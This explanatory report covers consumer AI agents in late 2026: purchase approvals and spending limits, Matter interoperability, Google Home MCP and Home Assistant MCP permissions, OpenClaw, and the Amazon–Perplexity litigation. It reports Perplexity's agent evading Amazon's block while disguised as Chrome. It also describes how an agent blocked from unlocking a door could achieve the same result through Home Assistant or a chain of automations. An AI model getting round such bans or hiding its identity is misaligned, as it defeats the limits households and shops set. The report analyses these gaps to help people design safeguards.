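
| System | What starts a run | How long it can run | What it may spend | Where a person must approve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini screen automation | A command | One task, with the phone on | Nothing by design; it fills the basket | The final step, messages, changes of address |
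| Siri AI | A request | The length of the conversation | Couldn't book an Uber in November 2026 | Sending money, deleting shared events |
| Gemini Spark | A request, a time, an email or news | Up to weeks, with devices off | Purchases the user confirms | Browsing, messages, purchases, web forms |
| Daily Brief | Each morning | One summary | Nothing; it supplies information | No step to approve |
| ChatGPT agent, at launch | A request or a schedule | One task, with devices off | Purchases the user confirms | Purchases and other consequential steps |
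| Claude for Chrome, at launch | A request | While the browser is open | Purchases the user confirms | Purchases, publishing, sharing personal data |

The approval column shows what each company designed its product to do, but any of these systems can fail to ask for approval when it should.

### From a full basket to a paid order

None of the agents in the table is meant to spend money while its user is unreachable, because the user has to confirm each purchase. An agent can buy things for someone who is away only if that person has approved the spending in advance, usually by setting a limit.

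When Google launched Spark in May, it said that Spark would be able to make purchases in the following months through the Agent Payments Protocol, Google's system for payments by agents. Google also said that users would still have to approve high-stakes actions. That leaves open whether a $12 grocery order would need approval or whether Spark might one day place it without asking.

Payment companies are building spending limits into the payment methods that agents use. Visa and Mastercard issue agents a kind of virtual card with its own spending limit and expiry date, according to The Paypers' *Crossmint debuts toolkit for AI agent payments*. Snaplii, a Canadian digital wallet, lets people load a fixed sum for an agent such as Muse, which Meta launched in September. Snaplii's *As Muse Tops the App Store and Instinct Raises $1 Billion* (2026) uses the example of $50. The agent never sees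 the owner's credit card, and if it misreads a page or someone tricks it, it can lose no more than the balance.

A payment limit is a stronger protection than an on-screen question, because a payment above the limit fails whether or not the agent knows when to ask.

Limits can apply to more than a single purchase. PYMNTS's *Coinbase Gives Customers More Control Over Agentic Trades* (2026) reports that in November the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase added controls for agents that trade on a customer's behalf. Customers can cap each trade and the total over 24 hours. They can also set a loss at which the agent stops trading until they turn it back on. The daily cap matters most for an agent that runs unattended, because many small trades can each stay under the per-trade cap and still add up to a large amount.

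A spending limit doesn't ensure that a purchase suits the buyer. PYMNTS's *Legal Context Protocol Logs the Terms AI Agents Accept* (2026) gives the example of a consumer who tells an agent to book a holiday for under $3,000. The consumer has approved the budget but not every choice the agent makes within it. A non-refundable $2,800 trip may suit one family but be a serious problem for another whose child has exams that week. The Legal Context Protocol, a new open standard, records the terms an agent accepted before it paid and halts riskier choices until a person approves them. This brings back the approval step and its delay, but only for some purchases.

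Agents also have trouble checking out. Crossmint, which sells payment tools to developers, describes the same two routes that exist inside phone apps. A shop's own connection for agents is reliable, but only some shops have one. On other shops' websites, an agent can use a browser, but log-ins, pop-ups and bot checks often interrupt it. Crossmint has an interest in making this sound difficult, but according to Google's instructions for Spark, it also stops when a site asks for a sign-in.

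Many people would not want an agent to finish a task even if it could. In a survey by PYMNTS and the payments company Thredd, 63% of consumers would let an agent compare credit offers, and 49% would let it fill out and submit an application. The gap is smaller than the products' cautious design might suggest, because applying for a loan or card in someone's name is a bigger step than paying for a pizza order, which Gemini leaves to the user.

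## Why do these products not work together?

Suppose a traveller tells her phone's assistant, "When I leave for the airport, lock up, turn the heating down, pause the groceries and book a ride." Products already on sale can do each task. Apple's Home app can lock a front door, Google Home can lower the heating, Alexa can skip a delivery and Uber can send a car. But in a home with several brands, a single assistant is unlikely to manage the whole request, for reasons that vary by task. The lock may belong to a platform that the assistant can't reach, while the shop may refuse to deal with outside assistants.

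### How Matter describes a device

An assistant can lock a door only if its software sends the command in a form the lock can process. The Matter standard provides a common form. It treats a device as one or more endpoints, each with its own function, so a double socket has one endpoint for each outlet. Each endpoint contains clusters, which are sets of related functions. The Matter Handbook, a developers' guide, describes clusters in terms of attributes, commands and events. On a lock, an attribute records whether the bolt is out, a command moves the bolt, and an event reports that someone has forced the door.

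The standard also lists device types and the clusters each type must have. Every Matter lock therefore accepts the same locking command, which a platform can send without knowing the brand.

The first version of Matter, a standard published by an industry body called the Connectivity Standards Alliance, came out in 2022 and covered basics such as lights, plugs, locks, thermostats and blinds. Later versions added robot vacuums and kitchen appliances. Car chargers followed in 2024, with the Alliance's *Matter 1.3 Specification announced, enabling energy reporting for Matter devices*. The Alliance's *Matter 1.5 Introduces Cameras, Closures, and Enhanced Energy Management Capabilities* describes the next major expansion, in late 2025, which added cameras and closures such as garage doors and gates. The current version, 1.6, dates from June 2026 and adds no new categories.

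Even when Matter covers a device, a platform may show fewer functions than the maker's own app, for one of three reasons:

- Matter may have no description of the function. A robot vacuum's mechanical arm is a likely example, because hardly any vacuums have one.
- The function may be optional in the standard, and the maker may have left it out of the Matter connection.
- The device may offer the function through Matter, but the platform may not have added a button or voice command for it.

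The last problem can persist for a long time. According to the Connectivity Standards Alliance's *Matter 1.6 Enables More Intuitive Setup, Multi-Ecosystem Experiences, and Context-Driven Control*, device makers and platforms will adopt the new features on their own schedules. A buyer therefore can't tell from the Matter logo on a box which functions will appear in Google Home or Alexa. Device makers also have a reason to keep their best features in their own apps, where they can sell subscriptions and advertise the next model.

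### One lock on two platforms

The traveller's partner has added the front-door lock to Apple Home, but the traveller uses Google Home. Matter's Multi-Admin feature lets the lock work with both. The partner asks Apple Home for a new setup code, and the traveller enters it in Google Home. The lock then stores separate credentials for each platform and obeys commands from either. According to matter-smarthome's *Matter 1.6*, the device itself grants the other platform access. A household with 30 devices may have to do this 30 times, and each device can join only a limited number of the platforms' networks, which Matter calls fabrics.

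The Connectivity Standards Alliance has tried to make sharing easier. *Matter 1.4 Enables More Capable Smart Homes* introduced Enhanced Multi-Admin, which lets platforms automate the sharing once the user has consented. Matter 1.6 adds Joint Fabric, in which several platforms manage one shared network. A device that joins this network becomes available to all of them but uses only one of its own places. A builder could set up the devices in a new house and later stop being an administrator without the buyer having to set them up again. But a household can use Joint Fabric only once its platforms support the specification.

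Two platforms that share a device can also give it conflicting commands. If the partner turns up the heating by hand and an automation on the other platform turns it down a minute later, an ordinary thermostat follows the later command. Version 1.6 offers an alternative called Thermostat Suggestions. A platform proposes one of the thermostat's presets for a limited time, and the thermostat compares the proposal with the user's preferences and recent changes. It can reject the proposal and report a standard reason. A household in a programme like Xcel's could also set the thermostat to stop an unrelated automation from overriding an energy-saving event.

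This would help the partner who has just turned up the heating, but make the result of the traveller's request less predictable. Her assistant would have to check the thermostat's reply before telling her that the heating had been turned down.

### Rooms, rules and history stay behind

When the lock joins Google Home, the platform receives a description of what the lock can do. It doesn't receive the rule in Apple Home that locks the door at eleven, the list of people who may open it, or the record of who came in last Tuesday. The household has to set up the rooms, rules and members again, and the old history stays where it was.

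There is no common format for moving a household's rules between platforms, and some rules would be hard to translate. For example, a rule that starts when a Google Home camera detects a raccoon near the bin would never run on a platform without that trigger.

Each platform also estimates separately who is at home. If Google Home uses only the traveller's phone to detect presence, it may treat the house as empty when she leaves, even though her partner is still there. Apple Home may have the correct information, but Google Home can't access it. Adding the partner to Google Home would solve the problem only if the partner agreed to share a phone's location with a second company.

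The four big platforms also focus on different things. *How smart home is becoming interface between AI agents and physical world* (Shivam, September 2026) compares them.

| Platform | Main assistant | What it builds on | How other companies connect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Home | Gemini for Home | Devices of many brands | Their apps can use Google's platform; some outside AI agents can connect in early access |
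| Alexa | Alexa+ | The assistant, with its knowledge of household routines | They bring their devices and services to Alexa+ |
| SmartThings | Bixby | Samsung's televisions and appliances, including data on food and sleep | Their devices can join SmartThings |
| Apple Home | Siri AI | Apple's devices and the personal information on an iPhone | Their devices join Apple Home; their apps adopt Apple's templates |

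Shivam argues that companies are competing to be the "control layer", the software between the AI and the devices, because it determines what an agent can see and do. This would explain why companies are more willing to support other companies' lamps, which make their platforms more useful, than to let a household move its rules and history elsewhere, which would make it easier to leave.

Google has opened some of this layer to other manufacturers. Akella (2025) reported in *Bringing Gemini intelligence to Google Home APIs* that developers could reach more than 750 million devices through Google's interfaces. Some Roomba vacuums can start cleaning when Google's presence sensing detects that everyone has left, and the smart-home company Tuya's app can control devices connected to Google Home. These links save households some duplicate work, but they extend Google's platform into other companies'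 apps, and someone who moves to Alexa still has to rebuild the automations.

### Why is it so hard to give an agent limited permission?

The lock maker, the grocery shop and Uber each use a separate account. To link one of them to an assistant, the user typically signs in on the company's own page and agrees to share access. The company then issues a token, a digital key that the assistant's software presents with each request, so the assistant never needs the password. The token usually covers a broad category, such as viewing and controlling devices. The traveller might want to let the assistant lock her door but not unlock it, and only until Sunday. The consent form will rarely offer that choice.

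An agent that works in a browser where the user is already signed in doesn't need a token, but it may be able to do everything the user can. Perplexity, an AI company that makes such an agent, has defended this arrangement by arguing that a user's agent inherits the user's permissions, according to Search Engine Journal. The arrangement is convenient, but someone who wants an agent to skip one grocery delivery may not want it able to read ten years of orders or change the delivery address.

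Some systems offer finer control. In Home Assistant, users choose which individual devices an outside AI application can reach, so a household can keep an agent away from one particular heater. Shivam reports that Google itself sets the restrictions for outside agents that connect to Google Home, such as a ban on unlocking doors. These restrictions protect people who would never open the settings, but users can't adapt them to their own home.

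According to Google's *Get started with Gemini for Home features*, opting in to Gemini for Home also covers eligible devices that people add later, so a household that opts in today would also be giving permission for an eligible lock it buys next year.

For the airport trip, the traveller would need to give roughly these instructions: lock the doors but never unlock them, keep the heating at 15 degrees or above, skip deliveries until Sunday, and spend up to $60 on one ride. She could enforce the spending limit with a restricted virtual card, and some platforms would let her enforce the lock rule. But she has no single place to write all the instructions and have the lock maker, the shop and Uber enforce them.

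### Amazon's case against Perplexity

A shop can also refuse an agent even when the customer has given it full permission. Amazon's terms require AI agents to identify themselves and restrict them to the public parts of its website, according to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026). The agent in Perplexity's Comet browser can shop in a customer's signed-in Amazon account, and it didn't identify itself.

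Amazon told Perplexity to stop and blocked Comet by its digital fingerprint, the technical details that let a website recognise a browser. Perplexity then released an update that bypassed the block, according to IAPP's *Amazon Perplexity dispute raises questions over AI agent liability*. In November 2025 Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking, and a similar Californian law.

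On 9 March 2026 a district judge ordered Perplexity to keep the agent out of customers' accounts while the case continued. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that the judge considered Amazon's refusal decisive, whether or not customers had agreed.

The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, lifted the order on 4 August. It concluded from how the agent works that the customer, with Perplexity's help, was the one accessing Amazon's computers. The agent takes screenshots of the Amazon page in the customer's browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which reply with instructions for navigating the site. The customer's browser then contacts Amazon. National Law Review's *When an AI Agent Visits a Website* stresses that, on the evidence before the court, Perplexity's servers never contacted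 Amazon's directly. The court also worried that Amazon's interpretation of the law could expose customers to criminal liability, according to Mondaq's *Ninth Circuit Vacates CFAA Injunction Against Perplexity's Comet AI Agent*.

This reasoning may not protect every agent. Gemini Spark can use a browser on Google's servers, and ChatGPT agent at launch used one on OpenAI's. When an agent works this way, the AI company's computer contacts the shop, so a court could reach a different conclusion. The Ninth Circuit expressly limited its decision to the evidence it had.

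Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, calling Perplexity's tool "uniquely reckless" (Konnath, 2026, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*). The court refused on 10 September (MediaPost, 2026, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*). Amazon then amended its complaint to rely more on contract law, and accused Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted.

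At a hearing on 20 November, the district judge indicated that at least one claim, about the actions of Perplexity's employees, might be viable (Eslinger, 2026, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*). In the latest ruling, reported on 1 December, the judge dismissed parts of the amended suit but allowed the claims about Perplexity's assistant on iPhones and iPads to proceed (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*). Neither company has won the case.

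### Security against the customer's choice

Amazon has also blocked Muse, Meta's new assistant. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that customers who sent Muse to Amazon in September saw a message that an unauthorised agent was violating the terms they had agreed to. Amazon had asked Meta to remove Amazon's shop from Muse, but Meta had declined.

Amazon bases its case partly on security, saying that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to capture and store customers' login details. Meta said at launch that Muse can use passwords and payment methods from secure storage without seeing them. Even if that is right, a disguised agent causes a problem for shops, which look for unusual behaviour to detect stolen accounts. An agent that clicks through an account at machine speed may look much like a thief's software.

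Amazon also argues that a business should be free to choose whether to take part, as a restaurant can with a delivery app. The comparison is weaker for Comet because a delivery app offers the restaurant's food to the app's own customers, whereas Comet helps people use accounts they already have with Amazon.

Perplexity says Comet only automates what the customer has told it to do. The digital-rights group EFF also calls the agent a tool that users operate, and objects to large companies using hacking law against newcomers. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity's AI Agents* reports that the institute and the American Civil Liberties Union also urged the court to reject Amazon's broad interpretation of that law. The court wrote that the order against Perplexity "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology".

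Amazon's strongest point is that agents should identify themselves, because a shop could then apply suitable checks. But Amazon's terms bar even agents that identify themselves from signed-in pages, where customers manage their deliveries. Security alone doesn't seem to explain that restriction. Amazon also complains that agents bypass its personalised product pages, and it has its own shopping assistant and a large advertising business to protect.

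Perplexity's argument from consent is also incomplete, because a customer's permission to shop doesn't require an agent to hide what it is. Engadget's *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot* reports Amazon's claim that the companies had agreed to pause agentic shopping in 2024 and that Perplexity later disguised its agent as an ordinary Chrome browser.

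The August decision does not require Amazon to admit agents. Shops can still block them technically and sue over their terms of service, so a customer may find her agent blocked even when the law allows her to use it.

### The phone that Chinese apps resisted

A similar conflict began in China in December 2025. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, released a preview of its Doubao phone assistant on a Nubia phone made by ZTE. The assistant could read the screen and tap inside other companies' apps, for example to compare prices in several shops. An ordinary app can't normally send taps to other apps, but ZTE, as the phone's maker, could let the assistant do so.

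Within days, some owners reported that WeChat, the messaging and payment app of ByteDance's rival Tencent, had logged them out or blocked them from signing in. Tencent said it had taken no special action and that its existing security checks might have been triggered. ByteDance switched off the assistant's ability to operate WeChat. Owners also reported trouble with Alibaba's shopping app Taobao, the payment app Alipay and some banking apps. On 5 December ByteDance announced that it would restrict the assistant in financial apps, some games, and apps that reward people for being active.

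There are good reasons for these restrictions. Software that reads a banking screen and taps buttons can do the same things as some fraudsters' malware, and an assistant that collects rewards all night defeats the purpose of paying people for their attention. ByteDance replied that the assistant acted only with the user's authorisation and handed control back for steps such as payment. This reply addresses concerns about unauthorised payments better than those about what the assistant can read.

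As with Amazon, security and competitive motives are hard to separate. In January 2026, Alibaba connected its Qwen assistant to Taobao and Alipay, which let customers shop through an assistant, provided they chose Alibaba's. A connection that Alibaba builds for its own apps is also easier to secure than an outside assistant tapping on the screen, so favoring Qwen doesn't prove bad faith.

### What European law can open

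Two European Union laws deal with parts of the problem. The Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, gives people access to the data their connected products generate. People can also have the maker send that data to another company, such as an energy adviser who wants a year of heating data. Makers must build easy access to the data into products they place on the market after 12 September 2026.

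The traveller couldn't use this right to lock her door, because it covers only data coming out of a device, not commands sent to it. The Act also excludes gatekeepers, the large platforms regulated under the EU's Digital Markets Act, as recipients, so a household can't use the right to make a thermostat maker send data to Google, Amazon or Apple. This keeps the largest companies from collecting even more data, but it also leaves out the assistants most people use.

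The Digital Markets Act goes further because it can require a gatekeeper to open its system. On 27 January 2026 the European Commission began proceedings on how Google must open Android to rival assistants. It issued its binding decision on 16 July. According to the European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings*, the decision covers 11 features, including these:

- Waking an assistant with a spoken phrase, even when the screen is off.
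- Using the contents of the screen and other context to make suggestions.
- Running actions that apps have declared through AppFunctions.
- Operating apps in a separate window, as Gemini does when it fills a basket.
- Continuing to work in the background.

The European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026) gives booking a taxi as an example of a task that people will be able to delegate to an assistant other than Gemini. Google has to make most of the required changes in Android 18, by 1 August 2027 at the latest. It has another year to let several assistants listen for their own wake phrases at the same time.

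For five of the most sensitive features, including screen automation, Google may restrict access to assistants that meet privacy and security standards. From May 2027, Google and independent certifiers will assess each application within four weeks of receiving it. Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026) criticises this for returning to Google some of the discretion that the Commission's draft had removed. The independent certifiers and the deadline should limit that discretion, though Google still drafts the terms. The Bruegel think tank's working paper *Artificial-intelligence competition in Europe* (2026) had called the stricter draft "substantive and well-targeted".

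Google appealed on 29 September. It maintains that Android is already open (Anews' *Google appeals against EU order to share data*, 2026) and that the decision would "weaken vital security protections" (Hindustan Times' *Google Appeals EU Requests on Android AI Access, Search Data Sharing*). The security concern is reasonable, because a malicious assistant with these powers could do a great deal of damage. But Google already gives the same powers to Gemini, and certification exists to keep out unsafe rivals. Google has also asked the court for a temporary suspension. According to Macfarlanes' *The Price Of Being A Gatekeeper* (2026), public reports suggest that this request concerns a separate order to share search data, so the Android deadlines appear to stand for now.

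On 9 June the Commission also ordered Meta to restore rival assistants' access to WhatsApp while it investigates, as Mayer Brown's *What's Happening In Digital Markets Competition Regulation?* (2026) reports. Three months later, Amazon shut out Meta's assistant.

### The airport request, part by part

The traveller lives in the United States and has a Pixel 10 phone with Gemini. Her thermostat is in Google Home and the front-door lock is in her partner's Apple Home. The back door has an older smart lock that works only with its maker's app. She has an Uber account and a recurring grocery order with Amazon.

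| Part of the request | What happens in December 2026 | Barrier |
|---|---|---|
| "When I leave for the airport" | Google Home can detect that she has left, but not that she is going to the airport | Platform: the home rule doesn't use her flight details |
| "Lock up": front door | Gemini can't reach the lock until her partner shares it with Google Home | Platform |
| "Lock up": back door | She has to use the maker's app | Device: no Matter support |
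| "Turn the heating down" | Works, though the maker's holiday mode may be missing | None for the basic command |
| "Pause the groceries" | Alexa for Shopping can skip a delivery; Amazon's terms keep Gemini out of her account | Commerce |
| "Book a ride" | Gemini can prepare the ride in the Uber app, then leaves the final step to her | Permission |

The condition at the start is hard to meet. Gemini Spark can read her flight details in her email, but its scheduled tasks start at a set time, on an email or on news, not when she walks out of the door. She could schedule a task for three hours before the flight. That would also fix a problem in her wording, because an assistant that waits until she has left will book the ride too late. It has to book the ride before she leaves and lock the door afterwards.

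Alexa+ would fail at different steps. It could skip the groceries and order the Uber, but it would need access to both locks and the thermostat. The traveller could install more apps and link more accounts until one assistant covered nearly everything, but this would take an evening, and she can do the whole request by hand in five minutes. The setup makes sense only if she flies often.

In Germany, the Android decision should let her use an assistant other than Gemini for the ride, starting in August 2027. It wouldn't make Amazon accept that assistant, and it wouldn't transfer her partner's rules from Apple Home.

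### Which barriers have fallen since 2025?

The barriers between devices have fallen more than the other barriers. Matter now covers cameras and garage doors, and its specification lets several platforms run one network, but households have to wait for products that use it. Google has begun letting outside agents control devices through Google Home, in early access for American subscribers to its Advanced plan.

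So far, the change on phones is mostly in the law. The Commission has decided what Google must open, but the deadline is eight months away and the appeal is pending. In the United States, Amazon has lost the order that kept Comet out, but it has since blocked another large company's assistant.

Moving rules and history between platforms is about as hard as before, and so is giving an agent a precise, limited permission that several companies will honour. These barriers may last longer than the lack of support for some device types. A lock maker gains from a common standard because it sells more locks when every platform can use them. But a shop that admits other companies' agents may lose the chance to advertise to its customers, and a platform that exports a household's rules makes it easier for that household to leave.

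## How far can one agent already control a whole home?

A household can now connect an agent of its choice to most of the devices in its home, provided they are all on Google Home or Home Assistant. Both platforms run MCP servers, so a program such as Claude can find the lamps, locks and sensors there and use them as tools. The agent can reach only what the platform's settings allow, and its design determines when it acts and whether it asks first. Agents in two homes with the same devices can therefore differ greatly in how much they do on their own.

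### Google Home MCP

Google opened early access to its Home MCP connection on 16 September 2026. The agents Google names are Claude, OpenClaw, Hermes and Antigravity, which is Google's environment for writing software with AI (Constantin, 2026, *Google Home opens to Claude, OpenClaw and other AI agents*). ChatGPT can also connect, according to Shivam.

Once connected, an agent can list the rooms and devices in the home, read their current states, look up past events and send commands. From those events, it can work out how many loads of laundry the household ran in a week, or how long the lights stayed on. A parent can ask what the children did when they got home and receive the camera clips. The agent can also play a spoken message on a Google speaker when it finishes a long job, or build a dashboard that replaces the Google Home app's screens.

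Home MCP is available only in English and only to US subscribers to Google Home Premium Advanced, which costs $20 a month or $200 a year, according to Digital Trends. Google released it gradually, and Bonk (2026) reported on 16 September in *Google Home is going agentic via integration with the MCP standard* that subscribers would receive it "in the coming weeks".

Setting it up is more like a programmer's job than a household chore. The user has to create a project on Google Cloud, Google's service for developers, and enable the Home interface there. The user then sets up a consent screen, creates a client ID with a secret, and enters the address where Google should return the agent's sign-in. Google suggests asking the agent to do all this. In September, Constantin found that the prompt Google supplied for this still pointed to a test server.

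An agent can connect only with the user's explicit authorisation, according to Tom's Guide's *Google just made a huge smart home move*. But that authorisation covers every device in the home, and Google, not the user, decides which actions to exclude. Google doesn't let agents unlock doors, and Tom's Guide adds that they can't open garage doors or disarm alarms.

Google warns in its documentation that, depending on the agent, the connection "can result in unexpected or even undesired behaviour". The warning is reasonable because Google can test its own assistant but not every program that somebody might connect.

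### Agents that write rules

A November update, which TecnoAndroid's *Google Home si aggiorna* dates to the 11th, extended what agents can do. According to GoogleWatchBlog, agents can now check and control thermostats, fans, air purifiers, robot vacuums, kitchen appliances and car chargers, among other devices. They can also read, create, change and disable the household's automations, but they can't delete them. Google still blocks actions that affect security. Its next update, on 25 November, focused on the voice assistant, cameras and thermostats, according to Infobae's *Google mejora la velocidad y fluidez de Gemini para el Hogar* (2026).

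Access to automations is probably the more important change. If an agent turns on a fan, the fan stays on until someone turns it off. If the agent writes a rule that turns on the fan above 26 degrees, the platform will keep running the rule next summer, even if the user has cancelled the agent's subscription. With Google's own Help me create feature, a person has to save the draft before it takes effect. When an outside agent writes the rule, whether anyone reads it first probably depends on how the user has set up that agent.

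Google also has a Home Developer MCP server, which is easy to confuse with Home MCP. Programmers who build products that work with Google Home can use it to search Google's documentation and diagnose faults that users have reported. Google says it works with code editors and programming assistants such as Cursor and Claude Code, and Google's *MCP Reference* covers the technical details. Someone who connects Claude to this server will get help with writing smart-home software, but won't be able to control the devices in their home.

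### Home Assistant's two sets of tools

Home Assistant's server can give an agent more power than Google's, and it leaves most of the limits to the household. In Home Assistant's *Model Context Protocol*, the documentation as of November 2026, there are two built-in sets of tools:

- Device control can read and operate only the devices that the household has exposed to voice assistants.
- The second set has the same name as the platform, Home Assistant. It can read every device, the logs and the history, reload the software that connects devices to the platform, and perform any action. Only administrators can use it.

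Press accounts such as Shivam's describe a system in which the user chooses which devices an agent can reach. This is true of Device control, but a new connection through the server's main address requires an administrator's account and offers both sets of tools by default. It will also offer any sets the household installs later. An agent connected this way could switch off a heater that nobody had exposed. Households that set up their connection before this option existed keep the tools they had selected.

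An administrator who wants to protect the heater can turn off the second set, or the household can connect the agent through a separate address that offers only Device control.

A read-only option removes every tool that could change something, so an agent could report an unlocked door but not lock it. This is a sensible way to try out an agent for a few weeks. The option is off by default and applies only to the main address. Each set of tools also has its own address, where the option has no effect. A second AI app given one of those addresses can still operate devices when read-only is on.

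The connections compare as follows.

| | Google Home MCP | Home Assistant: Device control | Home Assistant: administrator's set |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent can read | Devices, states and history | Exposed devices | All devices, logs and history |
| What it can change | Supported devices and automations | Exposed devices | Anything the platform can do |
| Who sets the limits | Google | Household, device by device | Household, for the set as a whole |
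| What stays out of reach | Unlocking doors and other security-related actions | Devices the household hasn't exposed | No device or action, unless the household restricts the set |
| Who can use it | US subscribers to the Advanced plan | Any household with Home Assistant | An administrator |

Many people choose Home Assistant because it runs on a computer in their own home. But Claude connects to it from Anthropic's servers, even when someone uses Claude's desktop app, so the household has to make Home Assistant reachable from the internet, either through Home Assistant Cloud or through its own remote access setup.

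A writer for Android Authority ruled out opening Home Assistant to the internet and installed an MCP proxy on a Mac instead. This small program passes messages between Claude's desktop app and Home Assistant within the home network, so nobody outside can reach the server. But Claude's model runs in the cloud, so the device readings it uses still leave the house.

By default, Claude asks for permission each time before using one of Home Assistant's tools, but the user can choose to always allow a tool. Checking a whole house may take a dozen tool calls, and someone who has already approved ten is unlikely to examine the eleventh closely.

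The platform can also use MCP in the opposite direction. Home Assistant's *Model Context Protocol Client* explains how the platform's own assistant can use tools from another service, such as web search. The default is more cautious here, because the assistant can't use the new tools until the user selects them. A household might prefer this if it wants to keep the assistant inside the platform and add only one or two outside abilities.

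### How OpenClaw works without a new request

An agent in an ordinary chat app does nothing until the user types something, and the MCP connection doesn't change that. Home Assistant's server doesn't support MCP notifications, which let a server send updates when something changes, so an agent using this connection has to check whether a door has opened.

OpenClaw can check by itself. It is an open-source agent that the Austrian developer Peter Steinberger first published, under another name, in late 2025. People run it on their own computer, often a small one that they leave on all day. It combines these parts:

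- A language model chooses the steps. The owner can use a model from a company such as Anthropic or OpenAI, or run a smaller one at home.
- A program called the gateway stays on and connects the model to messaging apps such as WhatsApp and Telegram. The owner can write to the agent from anywhere, and the agent can write first.
- The memory consists of text files. The agent saves notes about the household and its unfinished jobs, and loads relevant ones later. The owner can open and correct them.
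- Scheduled wake-ups start the model without a message from the owner. Some run at set times. Another kind, the heartbeat, runs every half hour by default and has the model go through a checklist. If nothing needs attention, the owner hears nothing.
- Tools let the agent run commands, edit files and use a web browser. Owners can add "skills", which are written instructions for further jobs, and connect services such as a smart-home platform.

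The owner might tell OpenClaw on Monday that a plumber is coming on Thursday morning and that the hall should be warm by then. The agent saves a note and schedules a job for seven on Thursday. At seven the gateway starts the model, which reads the note, checks the thermostat and raises the target temperature. Because the model works out the steps when the job runs, it could instead notice that the plumber has cancelled by email and leave the heating alone.

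Hermes, an open-source agent from Nous Research, similarly combines memory, messaging and scheduled jobs. When such an agent uses a model on a company's servers, only the surrounding program runs at home, although people often call these agents self-hosted. The company still receives the text and device readings that the model processes.

A half-hourly heartbeat runs the model 48 times a day, and the owner may have to pay for each run. If a door opens just after a check, the agent may not detect it for nearly half an hour, whereas an ordinary automation can respond within seconds. It is often better for the agent to write an automation and let the platform monitor the door. The agent then needs to step in only when something happens that the rule doesn't cover.

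### "Check the house is secure and fix what isn't"

Suppose a resident on a train sends this message to an OpenClaw agent connected to Google Home. Suppose also that nobody is home and that the locks accept a locking command from the agent.

| Tool call | Result | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| List the devices | Two door locks, two door sensors, one window sensor, a garden camera and a garden lamp | Read the doors and the window first |
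| Read their states | Window closed. Front door closed but unlocked. Back door open, with its bolt out | Lock the front door and investigate the back door |
| Lock the front door | Command accepted | Check whether the bolt has moved |
| Read the front lock again | Locked | Go on to the back door |
| Get the back door's history | Opened at 17:42; an automation extended the bolt at 17:47 | Find out who opened it |
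| Search the camera events | The resident's son left with a sports bag at 17:42; nobody has appeared since | Treat it as a door left ajar, not a break-in |
| Turn on the garden lamp | On | Retract the bolt so that the door can close |
| Unlock the back door | Google blocks the command | Stop and message the resident |

The son left the back door ajar, and five minutes later the automatic lock extended its bolt while the door was still open. An app that shows only the lock's status would tell the resident that the door was locked. The agent can combine the lock status, door sensor, history and camera to find a plausible explanation.

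To fix the problem, somebody has to retract the bolt, push the door shut and lock it again. Google's ban stops the agent from taking the first step. In this case the ban adds no protection, because anyone in the garden can already walk in. But allowing exceptions would require Google to trust either the agent's judgement or a sensor that might be wrong. A flat ban is easier to enforce and still works if someone has tricked the agent.

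Another difficulty is that the agent could lock the front door but not unlock it. If the back door had closed and locked properly behind the son, the front door would have been his only way back in. If he had also gone out without a key, the agent would have locked him out and been unable to let him back in. It could have asked the resident before locking the door, but the resident had told it to fix what was wrong, and an agent that asks about every lock isn't much help to someone on a train.

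Home Assistant's administrator tools have no equivalent of Google's ban, so an agent with access to them could unlock the same lock if it were connected to Home Assistant. A Matter lock can belong to both platforms at once, so an agent connected to both could unlock the door through Home Assistant after Google refused. The household would have to prevent this itself, for example by giving the agent only Device control and leaving the lock off the list of exposed devices.

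Google's ban also applies only to the commands an agent sends, not to what those commands trigger. In the apartment that Marghalani and colleagues describe, a moving robot vacuum sets off a chain of rules that unlocks the front door. An agent that started the vacuum might therefore unlock the door without sending the forbidden command.

The resident has more options than the agent. In the same month, Google promoted keyless entry in *From easier entry to smarter savings, here's what's new in Google Home* (Alexander, 2026). Someone with a compatible lock and phone can now open the door with a tap, and can also push it shut by hand.

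### What one agent adds to the separate products

In the example, the agent's main advantage was that it could compare information from several devices. It could also use information from outside the home, such as the resident's calendar. If a cleaner is due at eight the next morning, the agent could ask whether to leave the door for her. If nobody is due until Sunday, it could suggest calling a neighbour straight away.

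An agent with memory can also work on a problem for much longer than a voice assistant usually does. Suppose a family goes away for two weeks and asks the agent to keep the cellar from getting damp. The agent checks the humidity sensor and switches on a dehumidifier through its smart plug. The next day the reading has fallen, so the agent cuts the running time to save electricity. When heavy rain is forecast, it starts the machine earlier.

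A simple automation could switch the dehumidifier on above 60% humidity and off below 50%, which would be enough for most cellars. The agent becomes useful when the rule stops working, as when the humidity keeps rising on the fifth day although the plug is on. The agent detects that the dehumidifier is using almost no power and suggests that its tank may be full. It could then find the neighbour's number and draft a message asking her to empty the tank.

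Each step in this example uses an ordinary device or service, but one program can now move between them without the family planning the order of steps in advance. Tests of multi-step tasks can help determine whether current models do this dependably enough for a family to go on holiday.

### What is still missing

The agent can't empty the dehumidifier's tank or push the back door shut. Most homes have motors in only a few places, such as a lock, a garage door or some blinds. A robot vacuum with an arm can pick up small objects, but none is sold for closing doors. An agent can often detect a physical problem before anyone else does, but it then has to get a person to deal with it.

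An agent also has little authority to spend money. Home MCP gives it tools for devices but not for payments. Suppose the back door's lock is broken and a locksmith wants $180 to come at ten at night. An agent with a browser could find the locksmith and compare prices. To pay, it would need a card or a prepaid balance from the resident, who might well prefer to see the price first. The agent may also run into a log-in page or a shop that refuses agents.

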